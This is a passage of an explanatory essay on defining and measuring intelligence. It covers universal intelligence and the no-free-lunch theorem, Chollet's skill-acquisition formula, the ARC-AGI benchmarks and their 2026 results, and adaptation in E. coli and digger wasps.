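Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's failure to find the best actions becomes less of a problem if it explores more. But an agent that explores more still gets different scores on different reference machines.

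Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but point out that nobody has managed to define a natural one. This weakens the obvious defence, that nobody would choose such machines. Markus Müller tried to find a definition by looking for machines that other machines can easily simulate, and proved that his method gives no answer. We could also require a short translator to and from some machine we trust, but then we would have to justify trusting that one.

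We can rule out the worst cases without a perfect definition, much as we can reject a ruler with uneven marks. That leaves the milder problem in the table, where reasonable languages differ by a few bits and rank two agents in opposite orders.

### When every environment counts equally

If there are finitely many environments, we can count them all equally instead of weighting them, but this makes all agents equally intelligent.

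Take the smallest interesting case. An environment shows the agent one symbol, 0 or 1, and asks it to predict the next. There are four possible environments, and here are three ways of predicting:

| Environment | "Same again" | "The opposite" | "Always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0, then 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1, then 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1, then 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
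| Total right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Any other method also gets two right. Whatever the agent predicts after seeing a 0, it will be right in one of the two environments that begin with 0 and wrong in the other, and the same is true after a 1. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general result of this kind, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. As Hibbard summarizes it, all optimization algorithms, which are methods of searching for the best option, do equally well on average across all finite environments.

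Critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues have cited it against the idea of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, as the small case shows. If the two environments in which the symbol repeats have weights of 3/8 each, and the other two have 1/8 each, "same again" now scores 0.75, "always 0" scores 0.5 and "the opposite" scores 0.25. The theorem therefore allows a measure of intelligence, but only one whose weights favour some kinds of environment over others.

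Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for agents that receive rewards. He replaced Legg and Hutter's infinite set of environments with finite state machines, the kind of machine that Fogel's father and his colleagues had evolved to predict symbols. One reason was that the universe may itself be an enormous finite state machine, since by one estimate it contains no more than 10⁹⁰ bits of information. Another was that a finite set lets us give complex environments more weight than simple ones. In an infinite set, the weights have to shrink towards zero as environments get more complex.

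Hibbard then gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states and required that no environment ever be in the same state twice. Under these conditions, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

The proof pairs environments. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that gives 0 at that point but is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell the two apart until it reaches that point, so it receives 1 there exactly as often as 0. It also can't use what it learned afterwards, because that state never returns.

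Hibbard points out that our universe probably satisfies this condition, even though it sounds artificial, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. Yet learning clearly works in our universe, because the environments people and animals live in are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. In a random draw, the bread that fed you yesterday would be as likely to poison you today as to feed you again. Similar causes usually have similar effects in our world, and an agent can take advantage of that.

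Hibbard's remedy was to write the environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. Small changes in the agent's actions then usually have small effects, as when someone turns a tap slightly. He concluded that a measure's usefulness depends on how well its weights reflect our world.

This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it makes "universal" an odd name for the measure, which shows how well an agent can adapt to worlds that resemble ours in certain respects. For most purposes that is what we want to know. A dog couldn't cope in a world without any regularities, but that seems a poor reason to consider it less intelligent.

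### Tests that a computer can run

Even after we choose a reference machine, nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program for each environment. Suppose we have a 40-bit program for an environment and want to know whether it is the shortest. We would have to check what every shorter program produces. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that do. If a shorter program is still running after a year, we may not be able to tell whether it will ever produce the environment.

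*Universal Intelligence* answers that a definition needn't be a practical test. Mathematicians have a clear definition of randomness, for instance, even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. Kelvin's definition of temperature wasn't a practical test either, but he could estimate the error of real thermometers. We have no general way to do this for K, because we can find programs that work but can't tell how much shorter the shortest one might be.

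One way round this is to draw environments at random. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used a simple programming language called BF, which has eight commands, such as "move right" and "add one". They added a command that writes a random symbol, then generated programs by choosing symbols at random until an end marker came up, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, roughly in proportion to the weights in the formula, so there is no need to calculate K. An agent's score is its average reward.

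They had to make compromises. They threw out any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, because they couldn't tell whether it would ever stop. They also used each program both as written and with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness tested several learning programs, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. The simplest tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Versions of Q-learning, a standard method, estimated how well each action works in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, was a practical approximation of AIXI that built a model of its environment and planned ahead. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the programs finished in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials every score was lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned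 slowly. Which program counts as more intelligent can therefore depend on the length of the trials.

The results hardly changed when the researchers varied details of the language, such as the number of symbols. This is encouraging, but all the variants were similar. Legg and Veness admit that they tried only one basic reference machine, though they were somewhat encouraged that it was the first one they picked. Their other evidence is that the scores were what they expected. As with early IQ tests, this kind of agreement can show that a test isn't absurd, but not that it measures the right thing.

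José Hernández-Orallo had already designed a test in which people continue series of letters, with a calculated complexity for each series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g. Legg and Hutter praised the test but objected that the person taking it watches a pattern and never has to act.

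In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an interactive test for animals, people and machines of any speed and ability. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adjusts its environments to suit whoever is taking it, much as an optician moves to smaller letters when you can read the large ones. This saves time and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does, which partly answers Hibbard's complaint about easy questions.

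They also require each environment to respond immediately, to distinguish between better and worse agents, and to be balanced, so that acting at random earns nothing on average. Hernández-Orallo had separately designed a set of environments in which no action can trap an agent in permanent reward or permanent punishment. This excludes the kind of environment that Leike and Hutter would later use to make AIXI appear unintelligent.

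### Twenty people and an algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same exercises, from a simplified version of this test, to 20 members of a university department, aged 20 to 50, and to Q-learning, an algorithm then more than twenty years old. Insa Cabrera explained in a related master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), that one aim was to see whether the difference in scores between the people and the algorithm would match the real difference in intelligence.

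Each exercise took place in a small world of coloured squares, called cells, with certain moves allowed between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. Both appeared on the screen as neutral symbols, so the player had to work out which was which, as well as learn the pattern and reach the cells with positive rewards at the right time. The score was the average reward per step, between −1 and 1.

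There were seven exercises, with between three and nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. Together the seven took 350 steps, which the researchers thought people could finish in about 20 minutes. The researchers tested Q-learning on the same 20 sets of exercises as the people.

| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 |

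The difference could easily have been due to chance, and neither people nor Q-learning did significantly better at any size of world. Both tended to score lower when the pattern was more complex, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test was probably not general enough. A test might work well for comparing people with each other, or machines with each other, but be useless for comparing people with machines. They also listed other limitations: Good and Evil never reacted to the player, the sample was small, and the researchers had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on worlds of this kind. Legg and Veness suspected that the worlds had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

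The experiment involved only one simple algorithm, so it is no guide to how people compare with today's machines. The researchers' reasoning is more useful. They already believed that people were more intelligent than Q-learning, so they blamed the test when it failed to show this. A firm believer in universal intelligence could have kept the test and given up the belief. Legg and Hutter had themselves wondered whether humans might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses.

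In Carnap's terms, this is a conflict between exactness and similarity to the ordinary concept. A more exact concept can sometimes justify rejecting common opinion, as when biologists stopped classing whales as fish. The case for doing so here is weak, because the seven small puzzles are a tiny sample of all computable environments and left out nearly everything people have learned to deal with, such as solid objects, language and other people.

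### Environments that a system can perceive

If the sum includes too many environments that are irrelevant to the system, we could leave those out. David Gamez proposed in 2025 adding up results only over the environments that a system can perceive. Failing a task that depends on echoes too high for humans to hear would then not lower a person's total.

This would remove many irrelevant tests, but it would also make totals harder to compare, because the bat and the person would take different tests. A system with more senses would be tested in more environments, so it might get a higher total without adapting better in any of them.

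Chen objects that nobody can list the environments that a system can perceive. For a person, the list would cover every kitchen, street, card game and conversation, including ones that don't exist yet. Gamez's supporters could reply that we can take a sample instead, as Legg and Veness did. But Legg and Veness had a rule for sampling, which was to write programs at random. To sample the environments that a person can perceive, we would need to decide how often to draw a kitchen and how often a card game, and those frequencies would act as weights.

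## How can adaptation be separated from built-in knowledge and practice?

Universal intelligence is a measure of the reward an agent earns, regardless of how it came to earn it. A vocabulary test has the same weakness, since a child who learns quickly can get the same score as a slower learner who has more books at home.

The AI researcher François Chollet started from this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance. They can write their own knowledge into it (priors), or train it on so many examples that a new case hardly differs from an old one (experience). Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions, so a programmer could store the best move for each. The program would never lose, but if someone changed the rules so that three in a row loses, it would have no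 way to adjust. Its score at the original game therefore doesn't measure its ability to adapt.

Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which is how much new skill a system gains for the priors and experience it uses.

### The formula

In a slightly simplified notation, Chollet's measure is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- The tasks make up the scope, the set of things we want the system to be able to learn.
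- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach at a task, and ω is how much we value reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all such curricula.
- GD is generalization difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond the training. It is 0 if the simplest program that copes with the training also copes with the task, and close to 1 if that program is almost no help.
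- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training starts.
- E stands for experience, the useful information that the system receives in training, again as a share of the solution. Things the system already knows don't count. But if it fails to absorb a lesson and has to hear it again, the lesson counts twice.

The "solution" is the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. Chollet measures generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) by program length, much as Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of environments.

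Two hypothetical programs are learning a new card game. To keep the calculation short, we use one task with a value of 1, one curriculum, and a required skill of 0.8. The solution is 100 bits long, and the simplest program that handles the practice games supplies half of it, so generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.5. Both learners start with 20 of the 100 bits and have to learn the other 80. The quick learner needs each lesson once, while the slow learner needs each one five times.

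| | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 4.2 = about 0.10 |
| Slow learner with extra built-in knowledge | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.4 = about 0.29 |

The first two learners end up playing equally well, but the quick one scores about four times as high because it reached that level with much less practice.

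The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A programmer has written another 70 bits of the solution into the slow learner, which triples its score even though it still needs every lesson five times. The formula penalizes a bit from the programmer as much as a bit that the system learns the first time, so building in whatever the system would have struggled to learn raises the score. Chollet recommended comparing systems that start with similar priors, and this example shows why the formula needs that precaution.

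### Objections to measuring efficiency

Nobody can calculate the formula's terms, because they depend on the shortest program for a task, which we have no general way of finding, and on what a system knows at the start, which scientists have long disputed in the case of human babies. A supporter can reply that test designers can still use the formula to decide what to control. They should choose tasks that need only knowledge everyone has, allow little practice, and make each task unlike the ones before. This advice is sensible, but a test that follows it only limits priors and experience without measuring them.

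People also choose the scope of tasks, and they tend to choose tasks that matter to people. If the scope consists of card games and grammar, a bee that quickly learns which flowers have nectar gets no credit. Chollet accepted this and argued that intelligence is always relative to some scope, including human intelligence, which suits the kinds of problems humans meet. The no-free-lunch theorem supports him, because any measure that ranks agents has to favour some environments. Chollet's formula at least makes the choice explicit, but it can only rank systems as more or less intelligent over the chosen tasks.

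Another objection is that children may learn faster than adults. A five-year-old who moves abroad often ends up speaking the new language with a better accent than her parents, but few people would conclude that she is more intelligent. One reply is that this is a single task, and her parents would learn to fill in the country's tax forms much sooner. But they would do so partly because they can already read and do arithmetic, which the formula counts as priors. After we allow for those, the child might score higher than her parents on many tasks.

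A supporter could accept that young children learn more efficiently and that adults know more. That reply is consistent, but it shows that skill-acquisition efficiency differs from adaptive capacity, because people cope with new situations partly by using old knowledge. If a plane's controls fail in a way nobody has seen before, the passengers should want a pilot with twenty years of experience, even if a trainee would learn more from each hour of practice.

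Chen raises the problem that learning curves can cross. Suppose one chess student wins 60 percent of games against a certain opponent after ten lessons, and never gets beyond 70 percent. Another wins only 40 percent after ten lessons but 90 percent after fifty. The first student learns more efficiently if the required skill, θ, is 60 percent, but only the second ever reaches 90 percent. The order therefore depends on θ, and the formula doesn't specify its value. Researchers can show this dependence by publishing the whole curve, but then they no longer have a single number.

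### Puzzles that people could still buy

Since nobody could calculate the formula, Chollet built a test to accompany it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, describes how the series developed. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules require only core knowledge, meaning basic ideas about objects and shapes. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

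People still found ways to gain skill at these puzzles through built-in knowledge and practice. A 2020 contest on the puzzles drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent by having a computer try combinations of operations that a programmer had written by hand, which are a form of built-in knowledge. Later systems could use practice. A language model can invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. A new puzzle will then often resemble one it has practised.

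*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers without naming the test. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, matching the ARC puzzles' colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

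### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 small video games in place of puzzles. Each game is shown on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys and sometimes click. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The foundation's message to the models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to experiment to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and then win.

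The designers tried to control priors by leaving out language, numbers and familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key or green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. To rule out luck, they aimed for levels that a player pressing keys at random would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some easy opening levels. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private ones harder than the public ones and different from them.

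A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. In a hypothetical level, the arrow keys move a red block, a yellow tile turns it, and the level ends when the block fits a white outline. A typical person needs 20 actions: eight to learn the controls, four to discover what the tile does, and eight to finish. An AI system takes 28 actions to understand the level and 12 more to finish, for a total of 40. Its efficiency is the person's 20 actions divided by its own 40, or 0.5, and its score for the level is the square of that, 25 percent.

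In one of the foundation's examples, a person takes 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, which gives the system a score of 1 percent. In the official tests the system would score zero, because the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human. The score counts only actions in the game, so time spent thinking does not lower it.

The foundation squares the efficiency because it considered half marks too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring also favours a system that does very well on part of a game over one that does moderately well on all of it, which is odd in a test of adaptation to new situations. Suppose two levels count equally, and one system solves both with twice the human number of actions, while another matches the human on one level and fails the other. Both would score 50 percent without squaring, but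 squaring cuts the first system's score to 25 percent and leaves the second's unchanged.

Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. A system that beats the human number can get up to 115 percent for a level, to make up for a poor result elsewhere in the same game, but the total for a game can't exceed 100 percent. (The published formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 132 percent.)

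### What the human baseline means

Nearly 500 members of the public played the games at a testing centre in San Francisco, usually about ten people for each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But in ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, only 145 of the 342 attempts succeeded, or about 42 percent. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, while only two out of 14 finished another.

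The human number for each level is the median among the people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. A score of 100 percent therefore means finishing every level about as efficiently as a typical person who completed that level, which is far better than a typical person does overall. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

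At launch, the foundation used a stricter baseline, comparing AI systems with the second-best person on each level, and capped each level's score at 100 percent. It found that a lucky early choice could let one player finish in fewer actions than anyone else could, however well they played. In April 2026, it switched to the median person and raised the cap to 115 percent.

Changing the baseline from the second-best person to the median can have a large effect on the score for one level. Suppose five people finish it in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. A system that needs 20 would have scored 56 percent against the second-best person, but it scores 100 percent against the median. ARC Prize put the effect on overall scores at about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. That is as much as the best model scored at launch, so it would be a mistake to compare very low scores from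 before and after the change. The change makes no difference when comparing those low scores with later ones, which were tens of points higher.

### From half a percent to 100 percent

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 at 0.20 percent and Grok 4.20 at 0.10 percent. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent and beaten five public games that no model had beaten before.

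ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, with two set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The best score was 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own set-up, which also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes long conversations.

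The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, again with its reasoning kept, and that Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent without naming the set-up, but that score is too high to be from the standard set-up.

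| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | probably 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 2026 prize contest had a separate competition for ARC-AGI-3, which the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, four teams passed 85 percent, and the best reached 91.25 percent. The best score in the previous year's contest was about 24 percent.

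In a run at its highest reasoning setting with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. In its notes, GPT-6 Astra recorded the objects, rules and plans for each game in a shorthand it had made up.

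The comparison is uneven because people had almost no reason to limit their actions. The testers earned five dollars for each game they solved, however many keys they pressed, so it made sense for them to experiment quickly. A model can think at length before every move. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 each, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The result shows that the model needed less experience of each game than most people did, but it does not show whether the model needed less computation.

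### The same model with a better memory

OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July. Its staff couldn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped to solve open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. They looked at its attempts and found that the testing software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also began deleting the oldest part.

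They changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarized the record when it grew too long, instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stressed that it already used these settings in its own products. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but the foundation's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, on private games, found a bigger gap in percentage points.

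According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. It had good reason to worry about outside help. Researchers it had hired earlier saw three of the public games and then built software around a model. With one such program, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 percent on another. The researchers' strategy suited only the first game, so the improvement again came from built-in knowledge.

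Keeping a model's reasoning is different, because it gives the model no hint about any particular game. Someone who forgot their thoughts after every step of a maze, and had only their own notes to go on, might do badly because the notes were poor. Their result would tell us little about how well they learn mazes. The people at the testing centre remembered what they had been thinking when they pressed the next key, so in this respect OpenAI's set-up is closer to the test they took.

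Memory matters because the model's parameters are fixed, so whatever it learns about a game has to be in its notes, its past reasoning or the record of its moves. When the software deletes some of these, it removes part of the system that has adapted. The standard score therefore measures the model and its ability to choose what to write down, while the higher score measures the model and the memory its maker designed for it. The higher score is the better measure of how well the whole system adapts to a new game.

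Private reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a run of GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning setting at "none". The model still scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's set-up, 34 points more than with the standard set-up at maximum reasoning. Since there was so little reasoning to keep, much of the benefit may have come from a better record of the game.

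The standard score shows how models compare when they all work through the same simple interface, and it can rank them differently from their best results. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard set-up but is behind it in the foundation's table of best results. Mixing the two kinds of score is a mistake, though. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Part of that difference came from the model and part from the memory. The improvement in the standard set-up was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

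Neither score shows how much a model had practised before the test. Chollet's formula divides by all the relevant priors and experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within a game. By the spring of 2026, people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, so AI companies had plenty of time to train on similar ones, as the foundation warned they might. The private games were deliberately different, which makes it harder to get a high score this way, but outsiders can't tell how much practice contributed to the rise from half a percent to 100 percent. The human testers were not beginners either. Many adults have played video games for years, and the designers couldn't remove that experience by leaving familiar symbols out of the games.

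### Why the foundation does not call this general intelligence

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it leaves almost no room for a higher score. The foundation agrees that the model met the standard it had set, and calls the result a major milestone. But it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as being able to learn "any skill a human can" with no more training than a person would need.

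ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove this. In its report on the model, it adds that the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. It also thinks a general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which no model has yet done completely.

The last reason is the weakest, since people would also do badly if they kept forgetting their own thoughts. The others follow from the foundation's definition. "Any skill a human can" is a very wide scope, and 135 games on a coloured grid cover very little of it. A system can pass a fair test of one kind of adaptation without showing that it can manage the others. A critic may still suspect that the foundation will always find a reason to say "not yet", since *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between machines and people as a moving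 target, and the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

Running a school, for example, is never finished. People disagree about what counts as success, and a decision that worked last year may fail this year with different children. Problems also get worse while the head teacher is thinking about them. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the player acts, so a model can think for an hour before pressing a key and lose nothing, whereas an autopilot with reversed controls would crash if it took that long to adapt.

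## Is a system that adapts only within a narrow range intelligent?

ARC-AGI-3 at least makes the player deal with a different game each time. Many things adapt to only one kind of change. A thermostat turns off the heating when the room gets warm, skin darkens in strong sun, and some bacteria adjust their chemical sensors to the water around them. These examples give critics a simple argument against defining intelligence as adaptation:

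1. If the capacity to adapt is enough for intelligence, then thermostats, skin and bacteria are intelligent.
2. They are not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to adapt is not enough for intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. They can say that these things don't adapt in the right way, or over a wide enough range. The alternative is to accept that even bacteria have a little intelligence.

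Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation is too broad a concept to define intelligence. Their examples include tanning and bird migration, which is a successful adaptation to the seasons but partly instinctive. They add that it is sometimes hard to tell whether something is a successful adaptation. Psychologists generally regard confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe, as adaptive, yet it often leads to bad decisions. Chen also objects that the concept is too broad, using bacteria as the example.

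Some of these cases depend on whether "adaptation" includes evolution. A young cuckoo flies to Africa without having met its parents. Evolution adapted cuckoos to the seasons, but the young bird didn't learn the journey from experience. If confirmation bias is inborn, it is also a product of evolutionary adaptation. Such cases count against Fogel's definition, which includes evolution, but not against one that requires change within a single lifetime. The thermostat is also a weak example, because its mechanism doesn't change.

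Tanning is harder to dismiss. Exposure to sunlight changes the skin within a person's lifetime, and the change protects the skin. One could reply that this exposure isn't experience, since the skin doesn't pick up any information, but that reply doesn't work for bacteria.

### How a bacterium adjusts

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims towards certain chemicals, such as the amino acid aspartate. It swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so its swims towards the source last longer and it gradually drifts that way. It needs a memory to do this, because it has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago.

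The memory is in its receptors, the proteins that detect the chemical. *E. coli* can add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to its receptors and remove them again. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how this works. Suppose the cell swims into water that contains more aspartate:

1. Aspartate binds to the receptors and makes them less active. Active receptors produce the signal to tumble, so the cell now tumbles less.
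2. An enzyme called CheR adds tags, mainly to inactive receptors. The tags make the receptors more active again.
3. The receptors return to about their usual activity, within seconds after a small change or minutes after a large one. The cell tumbles at its usual rate again, even though there is still more aspartate around it.
4. If the concentration later falls, the receptors become too active and the cell tumbles more. Another enzyme, CheB, then removes tags from active receptors until their activity is back to normal.

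The number of tags therefore records the recent concentration. Resetting the receptors also keeps the cell sensitive. Otherwise, a lot of aspartate could leave the receptors completely inactive, and the cell couldn't detect a further increase. Because the receptors reset, the cell responds to percentage changes over a wide range of concentrations, so a rise from 10 units to 11 has roughly the same effect as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, call this return to the earlier level of activity "precise adaptation" and consider it crucial to the cell's sensitivity. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the cell can respond when the share of occupied receptors changes by about one part in a thousand.

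Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, tested how much the cell's range depends on the tags. The receptor for aspartate has four places where a tag can go. They made all 16 versions of the receptor, with each place either working or blocked. With all four working, the cells responded to a chemical that attracts them over a nearly ten-thousandfold range of concentrations. Each working place extended the range by slightly less than a factor of ten on average.

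The researchers also put cells in a dish where the chemical was more concentrated on one side. Cells with all four places working spread about twice as far towards the chemical as away from it. Cells with one working place or none showed no preference.

The bacterium clearly adapts, in the sense that experience changes it within its lifetime in a way that normally helps it find food. But it adjusts to only one kind of change. The cells don't digest the chemical in the dish, so those that swam towards it got no food. The tags change a receptor's sensitivity but carry no information about whether the chemical is worth pursuing.

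*Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* compares this resetting with the way eyes adjust to light. When you walk into a dark cinema, your eyes soon become sensitive enough for you to find a seat. This adjustment is useful and depends on recent experience, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. The objection counts against the view that any useful change through experience is enough for intelligence.

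### The digger wasp's bad reputation

Cognitive scientists have often used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of an animal that seems intelligent but can't adapt. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In a popular 1963 account, the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times in a row.

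The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks clever. David Fogel, who held that behaviour isn't intelligent if it never changes, also used the story and compared the wasp to a calculator adding 10 and 10.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did see one wasp repeat her check forty times. But he also tried the experiment in another colony of the same species, where the wasps soon began to pull the cricket straight in. Later observers got mixed results as well:

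| Observer | Repeated checks before the wasp pulled the prey straight in |
|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | None did; one wasp was still checking after 40 |
| Fabre, another colony | 2 or 3 for the first wasp |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | About 4 to 7 |
| Baerends, a related species | Up to 20 |
| Teschner, another related species | At most 3 or 4 |
| Brockmann, 31 wasps | 12 were still checking after 15; 10 pulled the prey in sooner |

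Of the other nine wasps that Jane Brockmann tested, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. Wooldridge repeated only Fabre's result, although a 1931 book that he listed as a reference included the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph.

The repeated check may also serve a purpose. Some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, so they have to learn to turn round outside before they can skip it. Brockmann thought the routine helped stop prey from getting stuck in the entrance.

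One of Walter Teschner's wasps nested on a steep sandy slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time, she took it by the middle instead of the front, pulled it up above the entrance and held it there with her legs while she turned. We would expect this from an animal that can change its behaviour when its usual method fails.

More recent research makes digger wasps look even less mechanical. The University of Exeter describes a study in which Jeremy Field and colleagues watched wasps feeding their young on a heath in Surrey. A mother could remember the locations of up to nine nests at once, among hundreds belonging to other females. Only 1.5 percent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. Mothers usually fed their young in order of age, but changed the order if one died. When the researchers swapped a mother's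 caterpillar for a larger one, she waited longer before bringing that larva more food, and started feeding other offspring in the meantime.

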